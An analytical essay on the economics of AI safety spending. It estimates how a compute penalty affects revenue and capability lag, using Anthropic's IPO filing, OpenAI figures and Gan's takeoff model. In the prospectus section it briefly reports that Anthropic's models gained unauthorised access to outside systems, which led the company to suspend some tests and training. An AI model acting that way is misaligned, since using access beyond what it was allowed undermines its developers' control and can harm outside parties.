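Competition may also have contributed. A close reading of the filing, published on the blog thezvi, attributes the weak quarter partly to Anthropic's models losing ground in practical quality while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed users. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* notes that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had risen tenfold since early August, and that many companies had begun to limit their engineers' spending on AI. If customers did leave for a better model, that suggests a high β, although Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in three months.

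Anthropic's annualised revenue reached about $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Three months of growth at that monthly rate would compound to 48 percent, the same pace as in the third quarter (author's arithmetic). This growth doesn't suggest that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, another possibility that Understanding AI raises.

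### Why one company's growth can't reveal β

β compares two developers at the same date, whereas Anthropic's accounts follow one developer through a period in which almost everything about its market changed. Any value of β fits the first-half figures if other causes account for the rest of the growth:

| True β | Revenue growth due to 3.84 times the compute | Growth due to everything else |
|---|---|---|
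| 0.5 | 2.0× | 7.2× |
| 1.0 | 3.8× | 3.7× |
| 1.5 | 7.5× | 1.9× |

(Author's arithmetic.)

"Everything else" includes efficiency gains, new customers learning what the models can do, and new products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which came out in early 2025, at the start of the period. Gundlach and colleagues use a 3.92-fold yearly gain from hardware and algorithms. If we count effective compute with that gain instead of dollars, Anthropic's compute rose 15-fold rather than 3.84-fold, and the elasticity falls from 2.0 to 0.97, which is below the threshold (author's arithmetic).

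The timing of purchases also distorts the figures. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the compute it used in early 2026 reflects demand forecasts from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Demand then grew faster than capacity, and revenue per compute dollar rose. With weaker demand, the same chips would have earned less and the measured elasticity would have been lower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* that the company could go bankrupt if it misjudged its growth by a single year.

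Anthropic also had more demand than it could serve. When customers are waiting, an extra chip brings in revenue whether or not the model has improved, and revenue can rise in proportion to serving compute. A 20 percent cut to serving compute would then reduce revenue by up to 20 percent, which is a β of about 1, even if customers don't care about small differences in quality. Such a developer could protect its sales by taking the whole penalty from research. Serving used at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so research and other uses would shrink by about 27 percent (author's arithmetic), and later models would be weaker.

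### OpenAI as a comparison

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 allow a rough comparison with Anthropic for that year. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. These figures became public through reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron, not an official filing. In the same year, Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and spent $7.3 billion on compute.

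If OpenAI paid Microsoft $17 billion, all of it for compute, Anthropic had 43 percent of OpenAI's compute and 35 percent of its revenue. That gives a β of 1.2 (author's arithmetic), provided that the companies differed only in compute. The result is very sensitive to OpenAI's compute bill, which could be lower than $17 billion because the payments may cover other things, or higher because OpenAI has other suppliers. A bill of $13 billion would give a β of 1.8, and $22 billion would give 0.95 (author's arithmetic). OpenAI also had the better-known consumer product, which would have brought it more revenue at any level of compute.

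Comparing growth rates removes the effect of permanent differences between developers, such as a better-known name. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published figures in January 2026 that allow this comparison. Annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, while computing capacity rose from 0.2 to 0.6 and then about 1.9 gigawatts. (Annualised revenue scales up the latest month to a full year, so in a growing company it exceeds the year's actual revenue.) Both grew about tenfold over the two years, which gives an elasticity of revenue with respect to compute of 1.02 (author's arithmetic). This doesn't show that β equals 1, because steady reinvestment produces an elasticity near 1 whatever β is.

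The closest thing to a test is to compare the two companies' growth. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years and OpenAI's grew 3.3-fold during 2025, a ratio of 4.2. The corresponding ratio for compute is only 1.2. Together, these ratios imply a β of about 7, which means a developer with 20 percent less compute would earn roughly 80 percent less (author's arithmetic). No evidence on customer behavior supports an effect that large.

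The calculation fails because the two companies' compute grew at nearly the same speed. The formula attributes the large difference in revenue to a small difference in compute, including the part that came from Claude Code's success and everything else that favoured Anthropic. The periods also overlap only partly, and dollars and gigawatts measure different things. The comparison does show that a good product can outweigh a 20 percent compute penalty for a year or more, but not how much the penalty matters when products are equally good.

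### Pricing a shortfall in capability

Another approach uses capability to estimate revenue. The AI Futures Project associates every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index with about ten times the revenue. At a 30-day lag, a 20 percent penalty lowers the safety-spending developer's score by about 1.2 points, leaving it with 10^(−1.2/15), or about 83 percent, of its rival's revenue. This implies a β of about 0.83, and the developer's total compute would then settle at roughly a third of its rival's (author's arithmetic).

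This β is just below the threshold, but the relation comes from growth over time and so has some of the same faults as Anthropic's naive elasticity. If the index rises 15 points a year, ten times the revenue per 15 points is simply tenfold revenue growth a year. With effective compute growing G-fold a year,

β = ln 10 / ln G

With tenfold revenue growth, β is 0.85 if effective compute grows 15-fold (the difference from 0.83 is rounding), 1.43 if it grows fivefold, and 0.59 if it grows fiftyfold. The threshold is exactly tenfold growth in effective compute, which equals revenue growth (author's arithmetic). Estimates of algorithmic progress are far too uncertain to determine which side of this threshold is right. The revenue figure is uncertain too. Using OpenAI's 3.3-fold revenue growth during 2025 instead of tenfold, with 15-fold growth in effective compute, lowers β to 0.44 (author's arithmetic).

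The relation also assumes that customers pay for absolute capability, so that a model with a given score earns the same revenue whatever else is on sale. That seems doubtful, because Demirer and colleagues found that models drop out of the ten most used within months. If customers pay for how a model compares with its competitors, the shortfall could reduce revenue by more than 17 percent or by less.

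The shortfall would cost the safety-spending developer more if unhappy customers moved to its rival instead of spending less on AI. If the two developers begin with equal sales and 17 percent of the safety-spending developer's revenue moves to the rival, it earns 29 percent less than the rival, because the rival has also grown, and β is about 1.5 (author's arithmetic). The shortfall would cost less if most customers were content with either model. The prices that Demirer and colleagues studied implied a β of only 0.14.

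### Revenue, investors and cash

The reinvestment model assumes that revenue pays for compute, but for most of Anthropic's history revenue paid for very little of it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives Anthropic's revenue and operating losses for 2024 and 2025, and CNN Chile gives its operating expenses for 2026.

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating expenses ($ billion) | Share covered by revenue |
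|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.39 | 3.37 | 11% |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 12.65 | 36% |
| January to September 2026 | 33.24 | 34.50 | 96% |

(Shares, and expenses for 2024 and 2025, are the author's arithmetic.)

If two developers received equal outside funding, a β of 1.2 for revenue would have corresponded to a β of 0.14 for compute in 2024, but would correspond to 1.16 in 2026 (author's arithmetic). Evidence from the years when investors covered most of the costs is therefore a poor guide to the future.

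Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding by the end of September and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its listing on 19 November, together with a sale of shares to business partners, raised more than $107 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). Roughly $105 billion of that, before fees, went to the company and the rest to its founders (author's arithmetic).

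Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, and the cash on hand plus the new money would cover just over half of that (author's arithmetic). Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, expects the company to run through its cash quickly if it can't raise more. The view on thezvi is more relaxed, since Anthropic had spent very little of what it raised, but both views can be right because the largest payments are not yet due.

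Fixed commitments make a revenue shortfall more damaging. At Anthropic's annualised October revenue of $81 billion, the payments due over the next year would leave about $10 billion for everything else. A 17 percent shortfall would be $14 billion, more than what remained (author's arithmetic). Anthropic's growth and reserves would probably cover the difference, but a developer with less cash would have to cut spending. Some contracts allow cancellation. For example, Anthropic can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice from early 2027.

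Outside funding also protects a weaker developer only if the amount investors provide doesn't depend on revenue. At the listing, investors valued Anthropic at about 18 times its annualised revenue. If they paid the same multiple for a company with 17 percent less revenue, selling the same fraction of its shares would raise 17 percent less (author's arithmetic). They would probably pay a lower multiple as well, since they are buying future growth. Anthropic's suppliers also invest in it, and Google has tied $20 billion of its promised investment to performance targets. With funding of this kind, a developer with less revenue can also buy less compute, and the percentage shortfall in compute is sometimes larger than the shortfall in revenue.

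### What the prospectus discloses about safety costs

Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, so nobody can calculate its compute penalty from the accounts. It does give some examples of safeguards delaying or interrupting its work. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

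When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 20 percent compute penalty causes the same lag as a one-month delay. But the delay happens once, and the chips can do other work in the meantime, whereas a constant penalty imposes the lag on every model.

Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it needs to release more capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models and hurt its competitive position. In thezvi's reading, the company plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety and will slow its progress only if the whole industry does. This is consistent with a fear of losing customers to rivals, but it doesn't measure that risk. Risk disclosures also protect companies against lawsuits, so they tend to list every possible problem, even those likely to have little effect.

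Safety can also reduce revenue directly, without using compute, when a developer turns away customers who break its rules. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. If stricter enforcement had removed 6 percent of revenue, the loss would have been the same as from a compute penalty of about 7 percent at a β of 0.85 (author's arithmetic). A rival with less strict enforcement could keep that revenue and spend it on chips.

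### Data that would identify the elasticity

To estimate β properly, a researcher would need quarterly revenue and usable compute for several developers. For any two of them, with revenues R₁ and R₂ and usable compute U₁ and U₂, the equation is

change in ln(R₁/R₂) = β × change in ln(U₁/U₂) + other causes

Taking ratios removes growth that both developers share, and taking changes removes lasting differences between them. Neither removes the other causes, because a developer with a successful product will both earn more and buy more chips. The researcher therefore needs changes in compute that are unrelated to demand, ideally from a data centre that opens late because of a construction problem. Anthropic's contracts with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda include delivery targets, so dated records of such delays may well exist.

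Even with good data, a clear answer would take years. Suppose unrelated causes typically move relative revenue by 20 percent a quarter, and chance changes in supply move relative compute by the same amount. Distinguishing a β of 0.8 from a β of 1 would then take about 100 independent observations. Comparing four developers with a fifth gives four observations a quarter, so collecting 100 would take 25 quarters (author's arithmetic; the noise levels are invented). The researcher would also have to account for the time between buying chips and selling the model trained on them. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, which should at least add a second set of public accounts.

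A developer could learn part of the answer much sooner by giving a random sample of customers a model one month older than everyone else's and comparing how much the two groups spend. A 20 percent penalty causes a lag of about a month, so the difference in spending would show how much revenue the penalty costs in the short run. The experiment would miss losses from customers who take longer to switch and from those who choose a supplier by its reputation for having the best model.

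## A constant research share when AI speeds up AI research

AI developers now use their own models to help build the next ones, so a weaker model can slow its developer's research even if the developer loses no sales. A small shortfall in capability could therefore grow through slower research as well as through lower revenue.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this situation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, first set out the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). It covers a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI model able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and advances each month by

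F′ = φ(F) · √(x·K(t)), with K(t) = K0·2^(t/6)

Here t is time in months, K is the developer's total compute and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. Compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The function φ(F) measures how productive research is with a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1.

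In Gan's calibration, a developer at full speed puts half its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and calls the calibration illustrative.

### The arrival date

To find when a developer with a different research share reaches F = 1, first divide both sides of the equation by φ(F):

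F′/φ(F) = √(x·K0) · 2^(t/12)

The right-hand side now depends only on the date and the research share. Adding up both sides from the start to the arrival date T turns the left-hand side into the fixed amount of research that any developer has to do to get from 0 to 1, and the right-hand side into a constant times √x · (2^(T/12) − 1).

Finally, compare this with the full-speed developer, which has research share x0 = 0.5 and arrives at month 18. Both developers have to do the same amount of research, so

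2^(T/12) = 1 + √(x0/x) · (2^(18/12) − 1)

The last bracket is 1.83. If a developer halves its research share to 25 percent, the square root is 1.41 and the right-hand side is 3.59, so the developer arrives at month 22.1, or 4.1 months late. Halving the research share doesn't double the time, partly because of the square root and partly because a slower developer does more of its research later, when it has more compute.

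A 20 percent compute penalty spread evenly across all uses lowers the research share from 50 to 40 percent. The square root is then 1.118 and the right-hand side is 3.04, so the developer arrives at month 19.3, about 1.3 months late (author's arithmetic).

This delay doesn't depend much on the uncertain inputs. It is 0.9 months if the pace rises with research compute to the power 0.3 instead of 0.5, and 1.7 months if it rises in direct proportion. If compute doubles every 20 months instead of every six, the delay is 1.8 months (author's arithmetic, with the full-speed takeoff kept at 18 months).

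### A bounded lag and a widening gap

The same equation gives both developers' capability at any date before the end:

| Month | Rival | Safety-spending developer | Capability gap | Time lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.3 |

(Author's arithmetic.)

Between months 9 and 18, the lag grows by about half a month, while the capability gap grows roughly thirteenfold. As with loss, the gap equals the progress the rival makes during the lag, and a month of research achieves far more at the end than at the start. At full speed, the pace of research rises 28-fold over the takeoff period. Better models account for a factor of 10 and additional compute for the remaining factor of 2.8 (author's arithmetic).

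The gap at month 18 is also large in practice. With equal compute, the rival's model would make research ten times as fast as at the start, while the other developer's model would make it only 5.1 times as fast. At month 9, the figures are 1.5 and 1.4 (author's arithmetic).

The lag could never exceed 1.9 months, however long the takeoff lasted. The simple time-lag formula gives the same limit, 59 days, when compute grows fourfold a year. The lag in the table starts at zero only because both developers enter the takeoff period on the same day. A developer that had borne the penalty for years would probably enter it 1.9 months late. By then it would have 25 percent more compute than its rival had on entering, which exactly offsets the penalty. It would therefore follow the same path as its rival, 1.9 months later. The capability gap would be 0.05 at month 9 and 0.39 at month 18 (author's arithmetic).

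How much the gap widens depends on how strongly better models speed up research. The next table varies only the change in research productivity. The rival always takes 18 months, and the safety-spending developer arrives 1.3 months later.

| Research productivity at F = 1, relative to F = 0 | Gap at month 9 | Gap at month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (research gets harder) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.04 | 0.11 |
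| 3 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10 (Gan's assumption) | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

(Author's arithmetic.)

If new ideas get harder to find faster than better models can make up for, the gap hardly changes, much as it stays fixed on the Epoch Capabilities Index when progress is steady. If better models speed up research a lot, the gap starts smaller and ends much larger.

Gan's capability scale stops at 1, so the gap closes when the safety-spending developer reaches 1 at month 19.3. If the equation continued past 1, the rival's capability would become infinite at month 19.2, just before the other developer reached 1 (author's arithmetic). A short lag is therefore a poor measure of the capability gap when progress is explosive. The model doesn't cover what a rival could do with a 1.3-month lead at that stage.

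### If compute depends on capability

The derivation works because both developers have the same total compute on any given date. Gan lists this among the model's limits, since compute grows at the same rate even for a developer whose AI is falling behind. If better AI brought in money for more chips, K would differ between the two developers, and the full-speed path would no longer give the slower developer's compute.

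Gan calculates in his paper on the allocation of compute that, without growth in compute, halving the research share would delay arrival by 7.5 months instead of 4.1. A 20 percent cut would delay it by 2.1 months instead of 1.3. The delay from a 20 percent cut would also be 2.1 months if compute grew only in response to the developer's own capability, because the developer would then gain nothing by waiting. If half of the growth came from capability and half from the passage of time, the delay would be 1.6 months (author's arithmetic).

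If lost revenue permanently slows the growth of its compute, the safety-spending developer falls further behind, and its lag has no upper limit. Under the reinvestment equation with a revenue elasticity of 1, its compute grows at a continuous rate 20 percent below its rival's. Together with the 20 percent cut in research, this slower growth delays arrival by 3.0 months and widens the gap at month 18 to 0.46 (author's arithmetic).

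Gan's assumption is fairly reasonable over only 18 months because, as he points out, developers buy most of their compute well before they use it. Anthropic's short-notice rentals in 2026 are an exception, and a developer with less revenue would have found them harder to afford. The assumption is much weaker for the years before takeoff, when a compute penalty has time to affect several rounds of chip purchases.

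### What a lag costs in the race for the market

Gan also models a contest for commercial leadership. The winner gets a prize, and a developer's odds against a rival depend only on the difference between their arrival dates:

odds = e^(κ × head start in months)

The contest sensitivity, κ, is 0.075 in his main case, so a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5, and a head start of 1.3 months multiplies them by 1.10. If three developers would otherwise have equal chances, one that arrives 1.3 months late has a 31 percent chance. With the longer lag of 1.9 months, each rival's odds against it are 1.16 to 1 (author's arithmetic).

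If the prize were divided in proportion to these odds, 20 percent less research compute would mean 9 percent less revenue (author's arithmetic). This is an elasticity of 0.43, well below the threshold of 1 at which a shortfall becomes self-reinforcing.

Gan derived κ from assumptions rather than data, so none of this is evidence about real markets. He assumed that three competing developers would each put half their compute into capability research even though this carried a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, then calculated how strongly the market would have to reward speed to make that choice worthwhile. If he had assumed that racing was more dangerous, the required reward would have been stronger.

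Gan also reports a version with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Its results imply a κ of about 0.01, at which 1.3 months changes the odds by only about 1 percent. The estimate of κ also depends on the prize's share of the industry's value, because the assumed research share determines only the product of the two. Gan sets the prize's share at one half. If it were one quarter, κ would double and the 10 percent would become 21 percent (author's arithmetic). When the full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the behaviour he assumed.

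The safety-spending developer can't count on its rivals to slow down with it. In the main case, rivals don't respond to small cuts in its research. Even when one developer cuts its research share to 5 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 44 percent. If every developer made the same 20 percent cut, for instance under minimum shares like those the AI Futures Project proposes, they would all arrive 1.3 months later with the same odds as before.

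The gap would also disappear if all developers published their capability findings immediately, because they would then advance together at a pace set by their average research share. With one developer at 40 percent and another at 50, both would arrive at month 18.6 (author's arithmetic). Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, which restores part of the head start.

### Taking safety compute from customers

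So far the penalty has reduced research compute. A developer could instead take the compute for safety from what it uses to serve customers. Capability research would then continue unchanged, and the developer would reach each level of capability on its original date. Gan compares these choices in his paper on allocation.

The next table moves 10 percent of all compute into safety, which raises the safety share from 5 to 15 percent.

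| Source of the compute | Research share | Customer share | Delay | Loss of services at the same model quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 40% | 45% | 1.3 months | None |
| Half from each | 45% | 40% | 0.6 months | 6% |
| Customers | 50% | 35% | None | 12% |

(Author's arithmetic.)

Customers lose 22 percent of their compute in the last row, but the value of services falls by only 12 percent because Gan measures it by the square root of compute. This assumes that customers would give up their least valuable uses first. In the first row, customers keep their compute but get better models later.

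Gan measures services as an index, not as revenue. Where demand exceeds capacity, as at Anthropic, revenue could fall by the full 22 percent, or by much less if the developer can raise its prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity just above one. With an elasticity of 1.1, revenue would fall by only 2 percent (author's arithmetic). But a developer probably couldn't raise prices that much if its customers could switch to an equally good rival.

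Lost revenue eventually reduces research compute too, though slowly. Suppose revenue is 22 percent lower from the first month and new chips arrive a year after the money for them. The developer then finishes the takeoff period only about five days late, compared with 1.3 months if it had taken the compute from research (author's arithmetic). Most of the damage would come after the takeoff period, which helps a developer that needs to keep pace only until then, but is much less helpful in a race with no end date.

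Timing can reduce the loss of services from either choice. For a fixed total loss, Gan finds it best to spend most of the safety compute early, when the developer has less compute and weaker models and so has less to offer customers. A constant safety share of about 15 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe in his scenario from 75 to 58 percent. For the same loss of services, the chance falls to 51 percent if the safety share starts at more than a third of compute and returns to 5 percent by halfway up the capability scale.

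Cutting research early also causes less delay, because the developer has less compute then and the same percentage cut removes less of it. A 20 percent cut during only the first six months delays arrival by 8 days, while the same cut from month 12 until the end delays it by 18 days (author's arithmetic).

In Gan's analysis, whether customers or research should give up compute depends on how much compute customers can use once research is finished. Delaying research means customers wait longer to get its compute. If they can use all of it, the wait is a large loss, and in the main case they lose less by giving up compute during the takeoff. If they can't, they lose less when the compute is taken from research.

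The answer also depends on the share of compute that research already has. If that share is above 64 percent, a developer loses less by taking compute for safety from research than from customers, however much compute customers can use. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that, on those figures, the compute should come from research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

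Gan's calculation is for a regulator that limits total delay to 12 months and otherwise ignores competitors. A developer in a race has a reason to choose differently. Suppose it divides its compute 73 to 27 between research and paying customers. Taking 10 percentage points from research would delay it by about 0.8 months. Taking them from customers would cause no delay but would cut the compute that serves customers by 37 percent (author's arithmetic). The developer has to weigh giving its rival nearly a month's head start against a large loss of sales.

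Actual safety shares may be smaller than these examples. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found that safety accounted for about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, and about 12 percent of the compute for research done by AI. Gan cautions that these figures rest on best-effort labels. A 6 percent cut in research compute would delay arrival by about 11 days in his model, and a 12 percent cut by 22 days (author's arithmetic).

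### How strong the feedback is so far

Whether the gap widens as in Gan's main case depends on how much AI speeds up research. In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates AI's part in research from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous work). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the work measured was fully autonomous.

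The rise is striking, but Claude itself measured it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

When AI does a share of the research, the gain in speed also depends on how long the rest takes. If 26 percent of research took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold gain, no more than a tenth of the original work could still proceed at its old speed (author's arithmetic). By Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic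 as Claude writes more code.

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic since 2024, a roughly fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, and gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers. The gains look smaller on measures closer to research progress, so the eightfold figure is a poor guide to φ.

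Gan's factor of ten applies between two milestones that have not been reached, so these results don't contradict it. They do mean that nobody has yet observed feedback that strong.

In Gan's model, progress speeds up even at constant compute, because its pace rises with capability. Cunningham and colleagues come closest to testing this. They ask whether progress would speed up by itself if researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They estimate that multiplying the efficiency of algorithms by 2.72 (the number e) adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that in the long run efficiency grows in proportion to research effort. Progress can then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents arrived.

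At 9 percent, the feedback has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to make a shortfall grow without limit. If each developer uses only its own algorithms, a 1 percent shortfall in other research inputs eventually makes those algorithms about 2.4 percent less efficient, and the efficiency shortfall then stops growing. Above 15 percent, it would keep growing without limit (author's arithmetic). On this evidence, the gap between two developers today should behave more like the first row of the research-productivity table, where it hardly changes, than like Gan's main case.

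That conclusion could easily be wrong. The 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithms and research effort both grow threefold a year. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is one estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the feedback is already strong enough (author's arithmetic). The 9 percent figure comes from engineers' reported gains and has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

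Strong feedback might also be temporary or narrow. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50 percent efficiency, which AI can make at most twice as fast. AI might become very good at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at the work customers pay for. The leading developer could then be far ahead in research but have only slightly better products, and the safety-spending developer would lose less revenue than you would expect from the gap in research ability.
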